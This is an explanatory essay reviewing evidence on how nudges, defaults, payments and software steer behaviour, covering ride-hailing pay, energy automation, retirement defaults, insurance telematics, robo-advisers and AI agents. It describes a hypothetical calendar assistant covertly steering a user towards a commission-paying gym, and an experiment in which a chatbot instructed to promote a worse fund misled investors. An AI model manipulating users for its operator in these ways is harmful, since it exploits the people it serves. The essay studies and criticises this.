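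Payments don't always beat nudges by as much as they did in Calgary. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and training in decision skills. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after it. Because this average covers all three methods together, it doesn't show which works best, but it suggests that halving an unwanted behaviour is unusual.

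### Messages written by AI

A language model can write a different message for each person, which might make nudges stronger. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) tested this in a campus survey with 1,416 valid responses. One group saw nothing about energy or water, a second saw usage figures and comparisons with other people, and a third, the AI group, saw the same plus conservation tips and estimates of possible savings. The survey measured intentions, which often differ from behaviour. Since the AI group also received more information, any advantage could come from the tips rather than the tailoring.

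*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) measured behaviour rather than intentions, in a five-week randomised trial of electricity and hot-water use among 233 university residents in Beijing. An AI agent wrote each person's messages and updated them using their profile and past interactions, while two comparison groups got ordinary feedback. A trial of this size can easily miss a modest benefit. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.45 or larger, though repeated meter readings would make somewhat smaller effects detectable.

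Online shops can put a nudge in the explanation that accompanies a recommendation. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that framing and statements about what others choose still worked when a language model wrote them for each user and product. The researchers had fixed these strategies in advance. They suggested personalisation as one possible reason the effect held up, but did not establish that it was the cause.

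None of these designs isolates the effect of personalisation. A cleaner test would send some people a message the AI had written for somebody else and compare the results. Until researchers do this, there is no good estimate of how much tailoring adds to an otherwise similar message.

### What the averages hide

Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that an average over such different nudges is often meaningless, and that the 8.7-point figure is an example. One odd study in the collection by Mertens and colleagues found that diners ate more on days when a cafeteria served larger portions. Replication Index explains that the effect on the main dish was d = 3.08 largely because everyone who cleared their plate had the same score, which made the standard deviation tiny. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. A larger portion is arguably not a nudge, since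 it changes the option itself.

People also differ in how easily their behaviour changes. A rise of 1.4 percentage points could mean that 14 people in a thousand changed what they did and the rest didn't. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which nudges worked just as well when people knew about them, but their effect depended on whether the person already wanted the option. An operator may therefore lose little by being open about a nudge, but the nudge is wasted on people who don't already want the option.

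Repeated acts, such as taking medicine every day, may be harder to change than one-off choices, such as choosing a meal. The same review describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect was 0.45 for environmental behaviour and 0.33 for food, but only 0.17 for health, where the margin of error included zero. However, the differences between these areas were not statistically reliable, and a correction for small studies brought the overall average close to zero.

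How hard an act is affects how people respond to payments as well as nudges. Mertens and colleagues describe an experiment with over 600,000 American households in which letters comparing each home with its neighbours cut electricity use by 2%. A short-term price rise of 11% to 20% would have had about the same effect. In Calgary, a discount only slightly larger than that price rise halved peak charging, probably because drivers only had to charge at a different hour, while the households had to use less electricity.

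If someone finds an act 3 units worse than the alternative, a nudge worth 0.1 units raises the chance that they do it only from 4.7% to 5.2%. An operator can raise a payment until it makes up the 3 units, but sending thirty reminders instead of one is unlikely to do so.

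## What can software that schedules time and work get people to do?

Defaults change behaviour more reliably than messages do, and scheduling software sets defaults constantly. It also chooses which slots to show, how to order tasks, which bookings to renew or let lapse, and how many steps a change takes, and it can do all this without refusing any requests.

Some charging software for electric cars already uses the slots it offers to influence when drivers charge. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) describes a pilot in which drivers who plugged in saw a menu of deadlines, with cheaper electricity the longer they were willing to wait. Most of the charging moved into the night. Drivers in a hurry could still pay more for a quick charge, but only because the operator had included that option.

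### One week with a calendar assistant

Suppose an office worker exercises once every weekday and always asks a calendar assistant to schedule a swim. The assistant's operator earns a commission from a cycling studio. In the choice model from the first section, the worker prefers swimming by 1 unit, so they would cycle 27% of the time, or 1.3 days a week, if both were equally easy to arrange. The assistant then takes the following steps, for which the figures are invented.

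| Day | What the assistant does | Cost added to swimming | Chance of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Offers swims at 6:30 am and 9 pm and cycling at 6 pm, with the 6 pm swim under "more times" | 1 unit | 50% |
| Tuesday | Books cycling provisionally and switches to swimming if asked | 1.5 units | 62% |
| Wednesday | Puts the longest task of the day last, so the worker has to rush to reach the pool before it closes | 1.5 units | 62% |
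| Thursday | Lets the pool reservation lapse at noon after one reminder, but renews the cycling class automatically | 2 units | 73% |
| Friday | Agrees to replace cycling with a swim once the worker has picked a pool, a lane and a time | 2 units | 73% |

The worker now cycles an average of 3.2 days a week, although they could have swum on any of the five days. If a unit is worth $4 to them, a discount with the same effect would cost the operator about $6.30 a class, or $20 a week, while rearranging the calendar costs it almost nothing.

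The assistant's records now also show a user who usually cycles, so if it learns from past bookings, it may suggest cycling next week even if its operator has dropped the commission. One week's log would not prove that anyone was steering the user, because even an unbiased assistant has to put some task last and some slot first. The pattern would show only over many weeks, or across many users whose changes all favoured the same studio.

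No experiment seems to have tested whether an AI calendar assistant can move people towards what its operator prefers. The nearest studies test whether such tools are pleasant and useful. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) tried a daily-planning agent on 12 graduate students. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), participants spent two 40-minute sessions organising seminars with an agent and rated their trust in it and their sense of control. *Togedule* (2025) compared ways for people to tell a meeting organiser when they are free. A fairly simple direct test would randomly vary which of two activities the assistant books first and record which one people attend.

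### Drivers who choose their own hours

Ride-hailing offers better evidence, because apps such as Uber have long had to get drivers to particular places at particular hours without giving them shifts. One method is surge pay, which attracts drivers to areas where requests outnumber free cars by raising what they earn there. Fares rise too, so some passengers wait or walk, which also reduces the shortage.

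A streak bonus pays extra for completing several trips in a row without refusing any. Suppose the bonus is £12 for three trips. A driver who has done two and is offered a £5 trip across town will earn £17 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so they will probably take a trip they would normally refuse. Spread evenly, the same £12 would add only £4 to each trip. Because the bonus is paid only at the end, a driver who stops after two trips gets none of it.

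Apps also offer the next trip before the current one has ended. This reduces unpaid waiting, but it also removes the pause in which the driver might have decided to go home. To stop, the driver has to turn down work. Each extra trip can be worth taking on its own, even when the driver had planned to finish an hour ago.

Drivers can also manipulate the system. Surge pay rises when fewer drivers are available, so a group waiting at an airport can log off together, let the rate rise and log back on. Each driver has a reason to return slightly early and take the first good fare, so the tactic presumably works best among people who know one another.

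Refusing bad trips is another way to hold out for more, but drivers worry that the app may penalise them for it. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, held a workshop with 15 British drivers. One described wondering, when no offers came, whether this was because they had just rejected two. The driver didn't know whether the app penalised refusals, but the suspicion gave them a reason to accept the next trip.

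The same researchers, led from Oxford, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to get a copy of their data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The study covers Uber's pay system as a whole and doesn't separate out surge pay or streak bonuses. It mainly compares the years before and after February 2023, when Uber began to introduce what it calls dynamic pricing. Drivers had received a fixed share of the fare until then, but afterwards the fare and the driver's pay varied independently from trip to trip.

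| Average pay, adjusted for inflation, before costs such as fuel | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour logged on and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Per hour driving to a passenger or carrying one | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that Uber paid for about 60% of drivers' logged-on time before and 53% after. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay per logged-on hour would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. By these averages, longer waits between trips account for roughly four fifths of the fall, and lower pay while working accounts for the rest.

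This matters for judging Uber's case, which rests on flexibility for drivers and shorter waits for passengers. Both benefits are real. A driver can work around school hours or a second job without asking anyone, and a passenger gets a car sooner when more drivers are waiting nearby. But Uber pays drivers only from the moment they set off for a pickup, so extra waiting drivers cost it very little, and it can shorten passengers' waits by making drivers wait longer. One driver at the workshop said that customers credit the technology when there are simply more drivers sitting around.

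Uber rejects the study's findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The average share of fares Uber kept was still 25% after the change, as the company maintains, but the median was 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and lost money on some other trips. Drivers can't easily check these figures, since Uber stopped showing them what passengers pay and forbids them to ask. Around the end of 2024 it began showing each driver a weekly average.

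The change also made drivers' experience less useful. Binns and colleagues built statistical models to predict a trip's pay from over 60 details, such as its distance and time of day. A model built on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, while one built on trips from 2023 did well on those from 2024. Drivers who had spent years learning which jobs were worth taking had to start again, though it seems they could learn the new pattern in time. Uber may keep changing the pattern. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and past behaviour. This resembles the landlord's method of learning a tenant's price from offers and refusals.

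The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, describes dynamic pricing as a system that reduces pay. Binns and colleagues say their design can't separate how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing and how much from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. People at the workshop said many new drivers joined at about the same time, which alone would lengthen waits. The 258 drivers had also volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

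Comparing the same people over time removes one of these problems. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose tended to accept a slightly larger share of offered trips. This fits the suspicion that the app rewards drivers for obedience, but drivers who get better offers would also refuse fewer of them.

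### Homes that respond to electricity prices

Drivers have to watch the app and respond to it themselves, but in energy, software can respond for a household. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares the two arrangements directly in a 17-month study with a Canadian electricity company and about 1,000 households. Three or four times a month, the company offered each participating household a few dollars to use less electricity during a randomly chosen three-hour period.

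| Who reduced the household's use | Share of invited households that joined | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The company, unless the household pressed a button to stop it | 42% | 26.3% |
| The household, with remote controls in an app | 48% | 4.8% |
| The household, by hand | 59% | 5.3% |

Households in the first two groups had the same controllers on their heaters, water tanks and car chargers, and the same rewards. Either group could get the other's result with a few taps on a phone. The groups differed in what happened if they did nothing, and that made a fivefold difference. The automated programme also achieved the largest average reduction across all invited households, about 11%, compared with 2% and 3% in the second and third groups, assuming that households that declined changed nothing.

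Attention explains much of the gap. On days when households didn't open the app, those that had to act for themselves cut their use by roughly 2%, while the automated ones cut theirs by 22%. Roughly doubling the top reward made no clear difference in any group. By contrast, a small payment halved peak charging in Bailey and colleagues' Calgary trial, but drivers there could set a timer once and earn the payment every night, while households without automation had to act again at each event.

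In larger British trials, people who acted for themselves did somewhat better. *CrowdFlex innovation project announces final domestic flexibility trial results*, from NESO, which runs the national electricity system, covers trials that offered 107,000 customers rewards for moving their electricity use into or out of certain hours. Customers did respond more to bigger rewards, and 80% of participants in the latest survey said they had shifted their use by hand. Those who used automation shifted only 30% more electricity, far from the fivefold gap in Canada. The Canadian comparison is the better test of what automation itself does, though, because people who chose to automate in the British trials may differ from those who didn't.

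In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) found that people hardly ever turned off software that rescheduled their air conditioning, though they overrode it now and then. The experiment took place in Ontario, where electricity costs most on summer afternoons. The researchers randomly encouraged some owners of Ecobee thermostats to turn on a feature that cools the house early and then lets it warm up during the expensive hours. The feature cut the air conditioner's running time between 11 am and 5 pm by 44 minutes, or 88%. Homes were on average only about a quarter of a degree further from the temperature their owners preferred, and two thirds of households felt no difference because they were usually out.

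Ecobee set the feature's strength to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 by default. Owners did override it on days when the house got too warm, so Blonz and colleagues conclude that inertia isn't the whole explanation. Most owners apparently thought a saving of less than 30 Canadian cents a day was worth the slight warmth. The result may not hold for every thermostat, since Blonz and colleagues cite earlier research in which owners' overrides reduced the savings. Those customers paid the same price at all hours, so they gained less by putting up with the heat.

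Car charging is easier still to schedule, since a sleeping driver doesn't care whether the battery fills at one o'clock or at four. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues (2026) studied a British tariff under which software decides when to charge the car. The tariff cut households' peak demand by 42%, all of which moved to cheaper hours. According to Evison (2025), in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills*, over half the households never overrode the software, and 85% of those who switched to the tariff kept it for the full year.

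The Intelligent Octopus Go tariff also influences how much charge drivers request. Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go* explains that a charge lasting more than six hours can run into peak rates, so the app warns drivers and suggests a lower battery target. With some makes of car, the driver then has to lower the target by hand in the manufacturer's app. This suggestion saves the user money, but an operator could present a less helpful one in the same way.

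### Getting people to hand over control

These results describe people who had agreed to take part. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) randomised nearly all the known electric-car owners served by a Californian electricity supplier, without first asking for volunteers. The main sample had 12,174 households. Some got an email inviting them to let an app manage their charging. Without payment, 1.0% joined, compared with 4.6% at $40 a month.

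In the choice model, that $40 was worth about 1.6 units. Getting half of households to join would take another 3 units, or nearly $80 more a month at the same rate. That estimate is probably too low, because raising the payment from $20 to $40 added hardly anyone, and no payment can attract people who never open the email. If every household that joined for $40 cut its peak use by 42%, as in Britain, peak demand across all the invited households would fall by only 2%.

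Part of the reluctance to join was about control. An invitation only to share charging data attracted about twice as many households as unpaid managed charging did. About a fifth of those who joined the managed programme never let the app manage a charge, though they still collected any monthly payment they were due. However, only five households actively withdrew. Inertia, which had kept most people from joining, also kept participants from leaving, so the hardest stage for an operator is getting its software onto the phone with permission to act.

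### When everybody gets the same advice

A price gives everyone the same incentive at the same time, which can cause problems if many people respond at once. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta to rewards for charging in cheap hours, managed charging or neither. They then grouped the cars in tens, as if each group shared a transformer, the device that supplies a handful of homes. The rewards moved charging out of the evening peak, but so many cars then started at once that they would have overloaded the transformers more than twice as often as before.

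Managed charging, which charged the cars in turn, roughly halved the overloads, according to the summary of the trial in *The overlooked price feedback* (2026). Active users opted out of fewer than 1% of the adjustments. However, 20 of 70 cars left the managed group, compared with 9 of 70 in the group rewarded for charging during cheap hours. Software problems with Teslas explain some of the departures, but Bailey and colleagues can't rule out that people liked managed charging less.

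This problem is harder for navigation apps, because drivers do care which road they get. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a highway that always takes 30 minutes, or a shortcut that takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it. If an app sends each driver down whichever road is faster at that moment, they fill the shortcut until it also takes 30 minutes and saves nobody any time. If the app sends only 500 drivers down the shortcut, it takes 20 minutes and the average trip falls to 25.

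That is the best possible average, but any one of the 500 drivers on the highway could save nearly 10 minutes by switching to the shortcut. The app can keep them on the highway by hiding the shortcut, by paying them, or by giving each driver the shortcut on alternate days. Over a week, taking turns leaves every driver better off than if they all chose whichever road was faster. But drivers assigned to the highway on a given day would still save time by switching, so a rival app that showed them the shortcut could win them over, until enough had switched to make both roads equally slow.

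## What can software that manages money get people to do?

Scheduling software mostly changes how much time and effort an action takes. Software that manages money can also change prices and move money. A bank's app might transfer $50 into savings every payday unless the customer cancels. When the customer opens an investment account, the app may preselect one fund and show its price as several fees that few people can compare with another fund's. An insurer's app can quote each customer a personal price, or offer a discount to drivers who let it record how they drive.

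### Automatic saving

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that takes contributions out of each paycheck, and many add a matching contribution. Under automatic enrolment, new employees contribute unless they opt out. Research going back to Madrian and Shea (2001), cited in *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), found that this greatly increases the share of employees who contribute. Some employers add a second default, auto-escalation, which typically raises the contribution by 1% of income each year.

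The effect on total saving is much smaller. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced one or both defaults only for new employees between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. A projection from the first year's contributions, much like those in early research, suggests that the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues accounted for what happened later, the increase was 0.6%. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

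One reason the effect of automatic enrolment can shrink over time is that people who aren't automatically enrolled catch up. In a hypothetical example, an automatically enrolled employee saves 3% of pay each year for four years. A colleague hired before automatic enrolment began saves nothing in the first year and 4% in each of the next three. After six months only the first employee is saving, but after four years both have saved 12% of a year's pay.

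People also opt out of automatic increases in their contributions. In 21 plans with auto-escalation, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An influential earlier estimate put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly measured whether employees had opted out before the first increase was due, not whether their contributions rose. According to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, the estimated gain at firms that introduced auto-enrollment and auto-escalation together fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers used actual behaviour.

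Much of the remaining loss happens when people change jobs. In plans with automatic features run by Vanguard, a large investment firm, 52% of new employees leave their employer within three years. Some leave before they have earned the right to keep the employer's matching contributions. In the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, people withdrew 42% of balances as cash when they left. Automatically enrolled employees more often left with small balances, and at the time an employer could by default close an account holding less than $1,000 and send its owner a check.

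Changes in people's other accounts also offset some of the saving, and the 0.6% figure doesn't cover them. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that extra unsecured debt, such as credit-card debt, offsets about 20% of the pension saving that automatic enrolment creates, although the people enrolled were less likely to get into financial distress. They also describe a trial that made it harder to find the option of automatically repaying only the minimum on a credit card. It did not reduce debt, because people adjusted in other ways. In another study, reminders to pay credit-card bills led to more overdraft fees.

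The 0.6% is a projection from a small sample of firms, and it assumes that people who leave behave the same way in every later job. A savings app might do better because its transfers can continue when the user changes jobs, or worse because money in an ordinary savings account is easier to take out. A payment can also strengthen a default. In Britain, the minimum default pension contribution rose in steps from 2% to 8% of income without a significant increase in opt-outs, but the employer contribution that people would lose by opting out also rose, from 1% to 3%.

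### Discounts for monitored driving

An insurer would like to charge careful drivers less, but it can't see how they drive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a recording device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and could beep when a driver did something that hurt their score. Drivers who joined got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%. At renewal, a good score earned them a lasting discount, while a bad one could raise their price.

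During the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 people than similar drivers who hadn't joined. Monitoring might have made people more careful, or careful people might have been more willing to join. Jin and Vasserman separated the two effects by following the same drivers after the device came off. Their claims rose by about 9 per 1,000 relative to the trend among unmonitored drivers. So 9 of the 14, or 64%, came from safer driving during monitoring, and the other 5 came from safer drivers choosing to join.

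The monitoring device was in place for an average of only 142 days. Adjusting for this, Jin and Vasserman estimate that drivers were about 30% safer while monitored. They can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that someone was watching. The estimate applies only to volunteers, and people who declined may have been less able to change how they drive.

The change in driving was temporary, like the change in charging times in the Calgary trial, but the insurer kept the information it had collected. Drivers whose scores were in the best fifth later made about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those in the worst fifth made about 40% more. The insurer could use the scores to set personal prices. Because its rivals couldn't see them, a safe driver couldn't take a good score to another company, and the insurer could keep part of the saving as profit. In Jin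 and Vasserman's model, making the data public leaves drivers worse off, because the insurer then has less reason to pay people to join.

American insurers can base each customer's price on risk, but regulators generally don't let them charge people more just because they are unlikely to leave. Fifteen states explicitly outlaw this. Insurers could gain a lot from such pricing, since Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer could save $284 a year by switching to a cheaper rival.

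Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring costs the average driver the equivalent of $93 in lost privacy, extra effort and other trouble, so a small discount doesn't attract most people. Insurers now also collect driving data through phone apps and connected cars. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, drivers can save as much as 30% or 40%, or nothing if the insurer decides they are high-risk.

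### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

A robo-adviser is software that chooses a mix of investments for a client and keeps adjusting it. Clients have already delegated the choice, so the operator doesn't have to persuade them to buy a particular product. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, brought a case over how the brokerage Charles Schwab had used this power.

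The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that between 2015 and 2018 Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory or hidden fees, and kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. It moved this cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined the amount of cash, but its own analyses showed that under most market conditions holding the cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk.

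Suppose, with invented figures, that a client has a $100,000 portfolio with $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank earns 3% on the cash and pays the client 0.5%, Schwab makes $250 a year, the same as from a 0.25% advisory fee. If the cash would otherwise earn 5%, the client loses $450 a year. An open fee of $300 would leave both better off, but clients might compare it with a rival's fee and go elsewhere.

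Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. In a statement printed in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, the company said that clients could avoid an advisory fee by letting it hold some of their money in cash, and that it didn't hide that it earned revenue. That could be a reasonable bargain for clients who know what the cash costs them. Schwab now discloses in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* that it earns income from the cash and that holding it lowers performance under certain market conditions.

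### Advice on two funds

Most financial chatbots give advice and leave the decision to the user. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether such advice can lead people to choose a dominated option, one that is worse than another whatever happens. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each investor received 100 tokens, worth 25p, in each of six rounds and decided once how many to invest per round. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest.

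The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 tokens per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 tokens per purchase and took 3%. If *x* is the amount invested per round, the final values are

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth.

Both funds follow the same index, so they grow at the same rate and the index's performance doesn't affect which one is better. Fund A is better when 0.91(x − 2) is greater than 0.97(x − 6), which simplifies to 0.06x < 4, or x below about 66.7.

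| Tokens invested per round | Left after fees in A, before growth | Left after fees in B, before growth | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.58 | 32.98 | A |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A |
| 67 | 59.15 | 59.17 | B |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | B |

Some investors got no advice, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. They gave it the fees and the investment amount, but no arguments or persuasion strategies. When they had asked the same model only to find the better fund, it was right 99% of the time.

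In one version the chatbot was just an AI adviser. In another it came from the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, might earn a bonus depending on their choice. Another group of investors chatted with a human participant who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted. Most of these human advisers were lay people, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

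| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The ordinary chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In the choice model, the push towards the worse fund had an effect of about 1.2 units, over ten times the average effect of the nudge units' interventions. This may be partly because everyone had to talk to the chatbot, whereas people can ignore a government email.

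Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, though an experiment of this size could have missed an effect of several points. The disclosure was also vague, so investors knew that the bank might gain from their choice but not which fund it wanted them to choose or how much it would earn. A plain statement that the bank earned £2.50 if they chose Fund A might have worked better. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on sponsored shopping advice in which explicit disclosure didn't significantly help either.

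Financial knowledge may not protect people much from bad advice. Investors who put in 67 tokens or more tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% did. But many of these investors may have just looked for the lower management fee, which happened to be the right rule for people investing that much. Users were also poor judges of the advice they got. They rated the ordinary chatbot 4.08 out of 5 for satisfaction when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

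It isn't clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers. Investors sent both about the same number of messages, and both relied mainly on arguments about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the AI's conversations as more persuasive, and these ratings accounted for much of the gap. A model may rate text like its own more highly, but a different company's model gave similar results. People may also have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

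The comparison with professionals is weaker. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the adviser promoted the worse fund, the difference between professionals and chatbots was not statistically significant. The lay advisers may also have struggled to tell which fund was better.

The stakes were small too. By the formula above, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, so many people may not have bothered to check the chatbot's advice. In real investing, an extra fee of half a percent a year takes about 14% of a sum left invested for 30 years. People might check more carefully when that much is at stake, although a bank would also have more to gain from influencing them.

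### AI agents with authority to pay

An AI agent authorised to pay doesn't have to persuade the user at the moment of purchase. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report from the Utah news outlet KSL, describes an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys the product once the price falls far enough. Consumers seem more willing to take AI's advice than to let it pay. KSL cites a Visa survey in which 23% of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. In a British survey cited by Greubel and colleagues, 43% of people who invest their own money said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

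Four of the biggest American banks now turn away AI agents that log in with a customer's details, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside agents can see accounts but can't move money on their own. These limits reduce the risk of theft and costly errors. They also give customers a reason to keep using the bank's own app, where the bank decides which products to show first.

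Card companies are making it easier for AI agents to pay. KSL reports that Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls. Mastercard has its own product, and one of its executives expects trust, loyalty, ease of use and control to determine how many people use such agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026).

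It is still unsettled who pays for an agent's mistakes. American cardholders can dispute charges they didn't authorise. But PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks, alongside a set of principles for agents that buy things, warned that users may have to pay if they authorised an agent and it misunderstood them. A bank may also be unable to settle a dispute from its own records, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

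Spending limits protect users from large errors more than from steering. A $100 limit stops an agent from buying a $900 television by mistake, but it doesn't stop the agent from passing over a $50 kettle for an equally good $80 one that earns the agent's operator a commission. Requiring the user's approval helps only if the user checks the alternatives. In the fund experiment, about two thirds of investors chose the worse fund when a chatbot recommended it, even though they could see both funds' fees.

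## Can an algorithm learn to design incentives that steer people?

A person can design a discount or a default without much help, but a long sequence of small rewards that depends on each choice somebody makes is harder to design because there are so many possible sequences. An algorithm might do better. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition to test this.

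Each participant in the experiment makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Contestants must place exactly 25 rewards on each option, and they try to get participants to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. Participants don't know that there is a target, and they never see what the other option would have paid. In the static track, contestants fix all the rewards in advance. In the dynamic track, they submit a program that places the next rewards based on the participant's choices so far. Even the static track allows about 6 × 10^46 different schedules, too many to try them all.

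### A pattern as carrot and stick

The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and assigned each person to one entry. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), the entry that drew the most choices to its target.

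RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before the gaps shorten again. A participant who notices the pattern can predict the next reward, which is the carrot. The stick is that the pattern stops if they try the other option and resumes only when they return to the target. The rules still require 25 rewards on the other option. RaCaS places many of them in rounds when the participant is likely to choose the target and leaves the rest until the end, so most people miss them.

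The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. In the choice model used earlier, this corresponds to a preference of about 0.84 units. That is roughly nine times the average effect of the nudge units' interventions, although each choice here was worth only a cent.

Participants who stuck to the target earned less, because it offers at most 25 rewards and people who switched could also collect rewards from the other side. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Overall, participants earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random.

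Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. They acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether participants liked predicting the rewards, enjoyed a feeling of control or simply disliked risk. Ordinary learning from rewards may also explain much of the preference for the target. Participants who tried the other option usually found no reward, so in their experience the target was better. Choosing it was locally optimal given that experience, which was misleading because RaCaS had hidden the other option's rewards. Testing a schedule that hid those rewards equally well but rewarded the target at irregular intervals would show how much regularity adds.

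### Intuition against mathematical models

RaCaS's designers started from a hunch. *Behind RaCaS*, their account of the work, reports that colleagues who tried early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers therefore present their win as evidence for qualitative psychology.

The organisers concluded almost the opposite. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) found that designing rewards with a mathematical model was the most successful method. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used CATIE, a model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, including inertia and exploration. It significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition and on Q-learning, a standard model in which people keep a running estimate of each option's reward and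 usually choose the option with the higher estimate.

The two papers probably disagree because they emphasise different tracks. CATIE seems to have produced the best static schedule, while RaCaS was a dynamic entry that could react to each person. The RaCaS team's static schedule, also based on intuition, drew about 64% of choices to the target, which *Behind RaCaS* reports was not significantly different from the static winner's result. RaCaS's lead of roughly 5 percentage points over the best static schedule may therefore come from its ability to react as much as from the appeal of patterns. The results don't show that either intuition or modelling is better in general.

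A model helps in designing incentives only if it describes the person well. Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein simulated a person who learns exactly as Q-learning assumes. A static schedule designed for that model drew 64% of the simulated choices to the target. Simply putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last drew 55%, and a schedule designed for CATIE drew 53%. Dynamic schedules drew 70% when designed for the right model and 52%, barely better than chance, when designed for the wrong one.

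### Training a program against a model of people

An operator can avoid choosing a psychological theory by letting a neural network learn from records of people's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, introduced a two-stage method for this. They first train a network to predict what a person will do next from that person's past choices and rewards. They then train a second program, the adversary, on this simulated person. The adversary's score rises whenever the simulated person does what the designer wants, so it gradually learns which rewards produce that behaviour. This takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with real people, so the researchers try the adversary on real people only in the final test.

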